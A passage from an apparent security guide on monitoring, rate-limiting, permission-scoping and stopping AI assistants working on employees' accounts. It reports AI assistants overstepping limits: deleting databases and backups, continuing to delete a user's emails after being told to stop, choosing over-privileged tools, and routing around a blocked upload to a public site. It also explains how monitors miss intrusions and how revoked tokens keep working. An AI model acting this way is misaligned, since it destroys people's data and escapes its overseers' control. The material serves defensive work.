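Labels therefore fix the problem caused by the speed rule, but not the base-rate problem. Missing labels also cause many false alerts. In the third row, the 1,000 unlabelled sessions account for 950 of the 1,440 false alerts.

The detector should keep scoring labelled sessions. Skipping them would save 100 alerts a day, bringing the total down to 400, but the detector would then miss every misdirected assistant and any intruder with a copy of an assistant's token.

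### Where false alarms come from

Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false alarms deserve as much analysis as real detections. A monitoring team can start by recording the cause of each false alert when it closes the case, because one cause may explain hundreds of alerts. The list below gives the likely causes on an employee's account.

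| Cause | How it looks | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| A bulk edit by the employee | Hundreds of similar changes within seconds, with ordinary work before and after | The application records a single import or "change all" command |
| An ordinary script | The same operations in the same order, often at the same hour | It doesn't explore first, and somebody in the company maintains it |
| Office automation, such as a rule that files every attachment | Short runs of operations at any time of day | Each run closely follows a trigger, such as an incoming email |
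| Accessibility software | Few or no mouse movements, or text that appears all at once | The pattern stays the same for that employee for months |
| A new assistant | Unfamiliar listings and searches, often on several accounts in the same week | The login service shows that employees have just given it access |
| A new model version | The gaps or the order of operations change for everyone who uses one assistant | The change starts on the day of the update |

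A break-in can also happen at the same time as an approved installation or update, so the team should check that the new pattern appears on the accounts that received the change and on no others.

Accessibility software mostly affects detectors that use browser data. The classifier that Choudhary and colleagues built relied heavily on mouse movement, but an employee who works by keyboard or voice may never move a mouse. She could set off alerts every day, much as Akamai's detector misclassified people who clicked one link and left. In an accounting system's audit log, she would usually look like anyone else because she still chooses each operation herself. A company that collects browser data should invite employees who use these tools to take part in testing. Comparing each person with her own history also helps, and doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability.

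Salesforce lists further causes of false alerts, including changes of role, accounts used for both administration and everyday work, and busy periods such as the end of a quarter. Predictable spikes from integration accounts, which connect one program to another, can also cause them. A baseline covering only three months can't show what is normal in the last week of the year.

The guide's sample log for an invented employee also shows how fast ordinary use can look. Before the suspicious activity begins, the log contains 11 requests for three of her usual lists within 14 milliseconds, as might happen when a dashboard loads.

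### What the detector misses

A missed intrusion goes unnoticed unless the company learns of it some other way, whereas a false alarm reaches an analyst. Axelsson shows that the low base rate makes misses even harder to notice, because almost every session without an alert is harmless, however bad the detector is. Accuracy is a useless measure here, because a detector that never raised an alert would still classify 49,995 of the 50,000 sessions correctly, or 99.99%.

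Checking random sessions that raised no alert rarely uncovers missed takeovers. The detector in the example misses one takeover every two days. An analyst who checked 500 unflagged sessions a day would find a missed takeover about once every 200 days. Random checks are better for finding common errors, such as assistant sessions that have lost their label.

A takeover can go unnoticed in an approved assistant's traffic. If the assistant normally reads 5,000 records a day, 50 extra reads under its token raise the total by only 1%. A daily count won't reveal them, but comparing the log with the assistant's transcripts might, because the extra reads don't match any task.

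Short sessions give the detector little data. At PocketOS, a single request deleted both the database and its backups, so there was no sequence of deletions to score. A company using the detector needs separate alerts for a few individual operations, such as deleting a backup, that go off however normal the rest of the session looks.

Missing logs are harder to notice because a system that has stopped sending entries looks like one that nobody is using. A daily count of each system's entries, like the count of labelled operations, would reveal a sharp fall.

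An intruder can also work slowly, so a human pace proves nothing.

Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, measured how often two common monitoring systems miss anomalous logins. They created 75 login scenarios on a test network and gave them to Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, and to a statistical detector in OpenSearch, which looks for departures from past behaviour. Wazuh missed 68.6% of the anomalous scenarios and OpenSearch missed 74.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, missed 11.8% when given a description of each scenario and instructions for judging it.

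The published percentages imply that 51 scenarios were anomalous and 24 normal. Llama wrongly flagged two of the normal ones, Wazuh one and OpenSearch none. Llama's false alarm rate was therefore about 8%, which would mean about 4,000 false alerts a day in the company with 50,000 sessions. OpenSearch's result is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flags one normal scenario in ten would still make no errors on 24 of them about 8% of the time. The study tested logins rather than assistants at work, but it shows how a small test can reveal serious misses yet provide little evidence about false alarms.

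### How to run the test

The team needs labelled sessions for each of the four possible causes of activity on an employee's account.

| Who or what acted | How to collect the sessions |
|---|---|
| The employee, by hand | Ask volunteers to work without an assistant for set periods |
| An approved assistant doing its task | Use sessions under the assistant's own token and check some of them against its transcripts |
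| A misdirected assistant | Put harmless test instructions in a copy of the system that contains only fake data, and add any real errors from the past |
| An intruder | Have authorised testers use a test employee's token, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an assistant |

The team shouldn't use the detector's own verdicts as labels, because the test would then compare the detector's output with itself. The team also needs sessions in which the employee and the assistant take turns, with a record of who did what.

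The number of harmless sessions in the test should depend on the false alarm rate the team needs. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions, its true false alarm rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A company can get that many from ordinary traffic, but it will have far fewer test takeovers. If the detector catches 18 out of 20 takeovers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

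Next, the team reserves some employees and some assistants for testing, and uses none of their sessions to build the detector or set its threshold. If the same clerk appears in both the training and the test data, the detector may do well because it has learned to recognise her. If a detector needs a personal baseline, the team can build one from a new employee's early sessions and test on later ones. The test assistants should include at least one with different application software, because detectors often fail when the software changes.

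Ordinary activity in the test has to vary as well. Axelsson criticised a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, on this point. When the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms didn't rise. He suspected this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same, but he didn't have the data to check. A company could make this mistake by training and testing on the same quiet month, so its test should include a quarter-end and a week when employees start using a new tool.

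The mix of sessions in the test also affects precision. Suppose the test contains 200 takeovers and 2,000 harmless sessions, and the detector catches 180 of the takeovers and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless sessions. Its precision is 90%. The detector in the example at the start had the same error rates, but fewer than 1% of its alerts were real. A supplier that quotes precision should also give the share of attacks in its test data.

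A better measure is precision at the number of alerts the team can read. If analysts can check 50 a day, the team adds the test takeovers to a full day of real traffic, ranks all the sessions by score and looks at the top 50. It should add only a few takeovers at a time, to avoid making them look too common, and repeat the test on different days. If the detector put 60% of takeovers in the top 50, a company with five takeovers a day could expect three of its 50 alerts to be real. The team should also report the share caught for each kind of attack, because a detector might catch most takeovers but hardly any misdirected assistants.

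Testers should measure delay separately, from the first harmful operation until an alert reaches somebody who can act on it, so that the result includes the time the logs take to arrive. The slowest cases matter as much as the median. Salesforce warns that some of its anomaly alerts, including those for unusual reports, can take hours because its software must first collect the logs and compare them with past activity.

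Finally, the team repeats the test whenever the assistant's model or application changes. It should run a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions before employees get the update. If the new version opens records in groups of 20 instead of three, the team can prepare a new baseline so that the update doesn't trigger false alerts for every user of the assistant at once.

### Public test data

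Public logs are useful for checking that a detector's code works, but they can't replace this test. Henshaw and Karmakar note that much of the research on finding anomalies in logs relies on established public datasets. They describe two language-model detectors, LogGPT, which was tested on three such datasets, and LogLLM, which was tested on four. Testing on system logs like these can show whether a detector flags an unusual sequence, but not whether it can distinguish the clerk's actions from her AI assistant's.

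Some older public data is closer to the problem. Carnegie Mellon University published simulated logs of employee activity, including insiders stealing data, and Los Alamos National Laboratory released login records in which it marked the activity of its own authorised attackers. Both collections predate today's AI assistants, so they can't contain assistant sessions.

To test a detector, a monitoring team needs corporate audit logs in which employees, approved assistants, misdirected assistants and intruders all use the same accounts. The sessions recorded for several of the experiments described earlier meet this need only in part. Wang and colleagues compared agents with students, but they recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements on a test website rather than audit logs. Zavrak's data and the simulated sessions behind TraceAegis contain agents' tool calls but no people working by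 hand, so for now each company has to make its own test logs.

### Salesforce's monitoring of Agentforce

Companies rarely publish figures from detectors in daily use, but Salesforce has done so for its monitoring of Agentforce, the platform on which its customers build and run AI agents. At a conference in March 2026, two Salesforce security data scientists reported that the system reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the text of the prompts (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*). Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026*, links to a recording.

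The fullest written account of Salesforce's detector is *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, an unofficial summary based on an attendee's transcript. According to this summary, the detector covers 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 agents active on a given day. Customers build their own agents, so Salesforce can't write one set of rules for them all. It also treats prompts as customer data that its security team may not inspect. The detector therefore monitors what each agent does, including how often it queries the database, what share of the data it reads and whether it opens fields that agents rarely use.

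The detector compares this activity with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation, and combines the results. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, an article on the same website as the summary, claims that a session is almost never unusual on all three by chance. But one harmless cause can make a session unusual on all three, just as one can explain the clues in the last section. For example, a company's first year-end export through an agent could be new for all three.

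The team scored the complexity of database queries, expecting intruders to write complicated ones. It later abandoned the score because the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly measured how a customer had designed its agent. Simpler features, such as the number of calls and how often an agent opened sensitive data, worked better. The early logs also recorded events but not the user or agent that caused them, so the security team had to ask engineers to add both.

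New agents cause many false alarms for about their first 14 days, and the speakers recommended warning analysts about this. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* reports that no published study has established the best length for this period. An agent that runs once a week would produce only two sessions in 14 days, so a minimum number of sessions is probably a better rule than a number of days.

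Alerts arrive 12 to 24 hours after the activity because the system processes its data in batches. That may be soon enough to find an agent with excessive permissions, but data could be gone for most of a day before anyone looks.

In *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Huang (2026) announces a talk on a related proof of concept at Salesforce, which used more than 30 features to group agents by behaviour and find outliers. She lists attribution and gaps in the logs among the challenges. She says the talk will compare agents with human users, but her summary gives no error rates.

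The figure of 30 alerts doesn't show how well the detector works, although it is an impressively small workload. The speakers recommended adjusting the detection rules until they produce the desired number of alerts, so the low number is partly a choice. A program that picked 30 prompts at random would produce the same number of alerts. The signal-to-noise ratio of about 60,000 to 1 in the unofficial summary is only the number of prompts divided by the number of alerts. In March the team was still working on a way to record which alerts had been correct, and the summary gives no miss rate.

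Thirty alerts a day across 55,000 organisations averages one per organisation about every five years. The published figures don't show whether misuse of agents is that rare or the detector misses most of it. Salesforce plans an exercise in which its own testers attack agents in a controlled environment and the team adjusts the detector to catch the attacks. This could show what share of attacks the detector misses, as long as the team keeps some of them out of the tuning and uses those only for the final test.

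## Limiting what an assistant can do and stopping it in time

An alert that arrives 12 to 24 hours late, as Salesforce's do, may be soon enough to stop a person and far too late to stop an assistant. The damage done before a stop is

operations = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke)

Suppose the three delays add up to 15 minutes. A person changing two records a minute will have changed 30 by then, while an assistant changing five a second will have changed 4,500.

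| Total delay | Person, 2 a minute | Assistant, 5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 300 |
| 15 minutes | 30 | 4,500 |
| 90 minutes | 180 | 27,000 |
| 12 hours | 1,440 | 216,000 |

A colleague could check 30 records by hand in a morning. The assistant, at five records a second, would get through all 400 of the company's customers in 80 seconds, so even a 15-minute response would come after it had finished. An alert prevents harm only if the whole response takes less time than the harmful job. Otherwise it helps an investigator find out what happened but doesn't limit the first loss.

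The formula also shows where to save time. If logs take ten minutes to reach the monitoring software, 3,000 operations will have happened before anyone sees an alert. Training analysts to decide in one minute instead of four prevents only 900.

### Working out a rate limit

A company can work backwards from the loss it could bear to set a limit on how fast an assistant changes records. If it could repair 300 wrongly changed records and needs 15 minutes to stop an assistant, the assistant shouldn't change more than 300 / 15 = 20 records a minute. If stopping it took 12 hours, the limit would be 25 records an hour, which would make most assistants useless.

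A flat limit also slows down small jobs for no good reason. Many systems therefore allow a burst of b operations at full speed and then a steady rate r, so that the most an assistant can do in time T is

b + r × T

With a burst of 60 and the same 300 records at risk, r is (300 − 60) / 15, or 16 a minute. The clerk's invoice session would run at full speed because its 43 operations fit within the burst. The main drawback of the limit is that a job covering 400 customers would take about 21 minutes instead of 80 seconds.

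The limit should apply to the employee's account as a whole. If each session had its own limit, ten simultaneous sessions could change 3,000 records in 15 minutes. The system that holds the data, or a gateway in front of it, has to count the changes, because an assistant that can run shell commands may bypass any limit in its own application.

The limit should count the records a request would affect, not just the requests, since one request can delete a whole database, as happened at PocketOS. A separate cap on the total for each task, say 100 changed records for the invoice reminders, limits the loss even if nobody notices the problem. Neither limit stops an intruder who copies ten records a day, or an assistant that sends one confidential file to the wrong person.

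### Fewer permissions than the user has

Removing permissions works without any detection. It eliminates old access that the employee has forgotten, such as the clerk's payroll folder, and reduces the damage from both errors and injected instructions. AWS advises companies to ask both what an agent needs for its work and how much harm it could do outside its intended use.

On AWS, a company that controls the agent's code can attach a "session policy" when the agent takes on a role. The agent then has only the permissions that appear in both the role and the session policy. For example, if the role allows reading, changing and deleting invoices but the session policy allows only reading them, the agent can only read them.

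An assistant's privileges have to be limited outside the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose, over 30% of the time, a tool with more privilege than necessary. Telling a model to use the least powerful tool is therefore weak protection if the powerful one is still available.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several kinds of limits, including limits on which tools the agent can see, which recipients or amounts it can enter, and how much data a tool returns. For the clerk's assistant, the most useful limit may be on recipients. If the mail server lets the assistant write only to addresses in the customer database, an email containing injected instructions can't make it send the customer list to an unknown address. The assistant could still send one customer's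 details to another.

Narrow permissions take up administrators' time and make some legitimate tasks fail. They also protect only if the assistant uses the narrow role, and a developer who chooses the credentials in a settings file can choose their own broad ones instead. AWS suggests a "permission boundary", which limits a role's permissions whatever else anyone grants it, but on a developer's own role it would restrict the developer too.

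### Tokens for one task

A short-lived token with permissions for one task restricts the assistant further, because the assistant's access changes with each task. Its weakness is that something has to predict which permissions each task needs.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments to test ways of limiting an agent's permissions. The system had 15 possible permissions, weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access that an agent with every permission would have. Adding a small language model that read the task and predicted which permissions it required raised the reduction to 84.4%.

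That figure overstates the system's performance because it also counts permissions removed by mistake. In 21% of the 100 tasks held back for testing, the system removed at least one permission the task needed, so the task would have failed or required someone to step in. Noyan had set 10% in advance as the limit for practical use. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cut the share to 11% but granted unnecessary permissions more often. For now, such a system seems better suited to suggesting permissions for an administrator to approve, or to logging what it would have refused.

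The system also trusts the task description. If injected text gets into that description, the system may grant the attacker's requests along with the user's. The company should therefore issue the token before the assistant reads any mail.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token can be used, but an assistant that is already misbehaving, at five operations a second, could carry out 18,000 before a one-hour token expired.

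### Reading allowed, deletion denied

Many reporting and search tasks need no write access. Denying permission to delete would have stopped the assistants at PocketOS and Replit, and it is much simpler than predicting which permissions each task needs. People would then have to do clean-ups themselves or approve them.

Removing the delete permission from the role is safest, because this also blocks deletions made through shell commands, which a policy based on AWS's context keys would miss. The company also has to look for other operations that destroy data, such as overwriting a file, emptying a field or shortening how long a system keeps old versions.

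Read-only access can still lead to a leak, as with EchoLeak, so a company with sensitive records needs to limit what the assistant can read and where its output can go.

### A person's approval

An assistant has to be able to take some steps that nobody can undo, such as sending the 14 reminders. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve these steps, but people often approve requests without reading them properly.

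According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code. That alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. More worryingly, paid testers in an Anthropic experiment refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of these, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%. People who wrote their own rules in advance let through the most, about 60%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They mostly chose "ask", then approved the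 action when asked.

People did slightly better than the automated reviewer in Yan's study but far worse in Anthropic's. One likely reason is that Yan's participants had only 18 actions to consider and nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding job. An office worker using an assistant is probably more like Anthropic's testers.

The wording of the approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any code.

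A useful approval request would describe the action as "permanently delete 312 customer records" and show the command only to reviewers who want it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) considers a harder problem, in which each step is acceptable alone but the sequence isn't. Its proposed screen links the new request to earlier steps, so a reviewer would see that the file about to be sent outside the company is the customer list the assistant exported a minute ago.

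Asking users for approval less often should also help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may need more changes. Approving a plan offers little protection unless something checks that the later steps follow it.

The approval step has to be in software that the assistant can't bypass. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting her real emails anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Users can also turn the safeguard off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A company that relies on approval should set the mode centrally.

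### Backups the assistant can't reach

Backups are the last defence when an assistant deletes or corrupts data. To survive a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a backup needs to be in a separate account whose credentials aren't stored on any machine where an assistant runs. The assistant's own credentials should not let it delete old backups or change how long the company keeps them.

How often a company backs up its data determines how much work a deletion can destroy. With one backup a night, it could lose almost a day of new records. For errors that accumulate gradually, it also matters how long the company keeps its backups. If an assistant has been entering wrong tax numbers for six weeks and the oldest backup is 30 days old, every backup contains some of the errors.

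Keeping backups in separate storage costs money, and someone has to practise restoring from them. Backups also don't help with a leak, because restoring the customer list doesn't remove the copy an outsider has.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

The last term in the delay formula can be the longest. Login services usually issue an access token, which the assistant presents to each system, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token may still work until it expires, because many systems check its signature and expiry time without contacting the login service.

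ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) says the resulting gap can last up to 90 minutes, long enough for the assistant in the table to carry out 27,000 operations. Microsoft addresses this with continuous access evaluation, in which Entra tells other systems about events such as a disabled account or a password reset, and those systems then reject tokens that haven't expired. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, says Microsoft 365 access tokens can't be revoked. That is too strong where continuous access evaluation works, but it is a safe assumption elsewhere.

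ERNW, a German security company, checked tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found that only 33 supported the feature. Those 33 included the mail, file-sharing and chat services, but not Azure Storage or Key Vault, where many companies keep data and passwords. Even for supported services, the application has to request a revocable token, and Microsoft's own applications often didn't request one.

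ERNW also measured the delay in three trials for each combination of service and event. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a token after 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes. Three trials are too few to show the worst case, and Microsoft warns that the delay can reach 15 minutes.

Revocable tokens can also last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, because Entra can cancel them early. A thief who triggers none of the listed events can therefore use a stolen token for longer. ERNW found that setting any "sign-in frequency" returns the lifetime to the usual range.

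Stopping an assistant by changing an access policy or removing it from a group may take even longer. According to Microsoft, such changes can take up to a day to reach services like Exchange and SharePoint, so an administrator who needs to act quickly should also revoke the user's sessions.

### The stopping procedure

A company should write these steps down for each assistant on its list and rehearse them, because the control that stops an assistant depends on how it logs in.

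1. Suspend the assistant. If it has its own identity, an administrator can disable that and leave the employee's login alone. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes a policy that blocks agents from acting on users' behalf across the company. If the assistant uses the clerk's own token, someone can close the application on her laptop. When a takeover looks likely, her account has to be disabled too, since sparing her login would spare the intruder.
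2. Revoke the refresh tokens, and any keys the assistant could have read from files. Revoking all of an employee's sessions in Entra makes her sign in again to every application. Some applications also issue their own session cookies, which Microsoft says Entra can't directly revoke, so an administrator has to end those sessions in the application itself.
3. Check how long the access tokens already issued will last. If the answer is an hour, remove the account's rights in the accounting system itself, or block its connection, instead of waiting.
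4. Stop queued jobs. A program that the assistant wrote and started can keep running without the model, and so can scheduled emails, cloud servers and other agents it has handed work to.
5. Keep the logs. Copy the assistant's transcript before anyone wipes the laptop, and save the contents of any temporary container. Entra keeps its risk detections for up to 90 days.
6. Decide which of the four causes fits. Until the evidence is clear, treat the case as a takeover.
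7. Restore data and access, in that order.

The cause determines what has to happen before step 7.

| Cause | Before restoring access |
|---|---|
| The clerk was working by hand | Confirm this with her by phone and record the false alarm |
| The assistant was doing its task | Find out how far it got, so that a second run doesn't send the same reminders twice |
| The assistant was misdirected | Remove the injected text or correct the instruction, and take away the permission it misused |
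| An intruder took over the session | Reset the password, and delete any keys, accounts and forwarding rules the intruder created |

Restoring a whole database from last night's copy would also erase the correct work colleagues have done since. If the log lists every record the assistant changed, the company can restore just those from the backup.

Microsoft points out that a disabled agent keeps all its permissions and group memberships, so it can use them again as soon as someone re-enables it, with no new approval. An administrator should remove any permissions and memberships the agent doesn't need while it is still disabled.

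### Microsoft's risk-based rules

Entra can carry out part of this procedure automatically through Conditional Access, a set of if-then rules that it applies when a user or agent requests a token. For agents, a rule can use the risk level that Entra ID Protection assigns from the detections described earlier. Microsoft provides a template for blocking agents at high risk:

1. Apply the rule to all agent identities and all resources.
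2. Set the condition to an agent risk level of "High".
3. Choose "Block" as the response.
4. Run the rule in report-only mode, which records what it would have blocked, and switch it on after checking the results.

Without such a rule, Entra could mark an agent as high risk and keep issuing tokens to it. Microsoft has a managed policy that blocks high-risk agents by default, but a company should check that it is active in its account. To stop an agent in an emergency, an administrator can select "Confirm compromise", which sets the agent's risk to high and triggers the rule.

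Suppose an agent that prepares overnight reports starts reading payroll files. The detection works after the fact, so it might take 20 minutes to raise the agent's risk level. The rule then refuses the agent a new token but doesn't cancel the one it already has. If that token has 40 minutes left and the payroll system accepts it until it expires, the agent has an hour in total, enough for 18,000 operations at five a second.

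If an agent using its own identity seems risky, Entra can only block it. Entra can ask a risky human user for a second factor, but an agent cannot provide one. Microsoft Tech Community fairly calls the system a "lightweight enforcement mechanism" compared with the rules for people.

The rule also doesn't cover the clerk's assistant. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that when an agent acts on a user's behalf, Entra issues the token to the user, so the rules for users apply. A rule based on agent risk therefore won't cover the assistant, and one based on user risk may lock out both the clerk and her assistant. Agents with user-type accounts also need a separate rule. None of these rules affects an agent that reaches a system with an API key, because it doesn't request a token from Entra.

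A stricter approach is to block every agent except those the company has approved. This would stop an unknown agent on its first request, without waiting for a detection, but someone has to keep the list of approved agents up to date.

### Automatic blocking or human review

A company has to decide which alerts should stop a session automatically and which should go to a person first. A wrong block interrupts legitimate work, and a late one allows damage while somebody decides. If p is the chance that the alert is real, W the cost of a wrong block and D the damage during the review, blocking first is cheaper when

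p > W / (W + D)

The figures below are invented. They assume a 15-minute review and a cost of $1 to repair each record.

| What the company would block | W | D | Block first if more than this share of alerts is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant changing 5 records a second | $20 | $4,500 | 0.4% |
| The employee's whole account, for the same activity | $300 | $4,500 | 6% |
| The employee's whole account, for 2 changes a minute | $300 | $30 | 91% |

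In the last section's example, about one alert in 112 (0.9%) was real. At that rate, it would be worth automatically suspending the assistant but not locking the employee's account. Locking her out is more disruptive because she can't do any work, and the disruption continues after the analyst spots the mistake. Microsoft says that if someone re-enables a user soon after disabling her, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

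The formula assumes that damage grows steadily, which is true of edits but not of leaks. A single export of the customer list does all its harm at once, so operations of that kind have to be checked before they run.

Claude Code's automatic check limits the disruption from a wrong block by refusing one operation instead of ending the session. Anthropic reports that the assistant usually finds another way after a wrong block, so the only consequence is a retry. If the check blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and its errors were independent, about 16% of sessions with 43 calls would contain at least one wrong block. That rate would be intolerable if each wrong block locked an employee out, but it is a minor nuisance if the assistant can try again.

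Anthropic's check begins with a fast filter that blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which the assistant had gone too far. A slower second look at the flagged calls cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A company whose assistant can delete production data might reasonably accept more wrong blocks in order to miss fewer real cases.

An assistant that is refused one action may also try another way to get the same result. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked that too. Because an assistant can easily get round a rule that forbids one tool, even by accident, it is better to forbid the result, such as any transfer of customer data outside the company.

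Claude Code hands the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it stops the process. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and they are more likely to read an approval request properly if they have seen few others that day.
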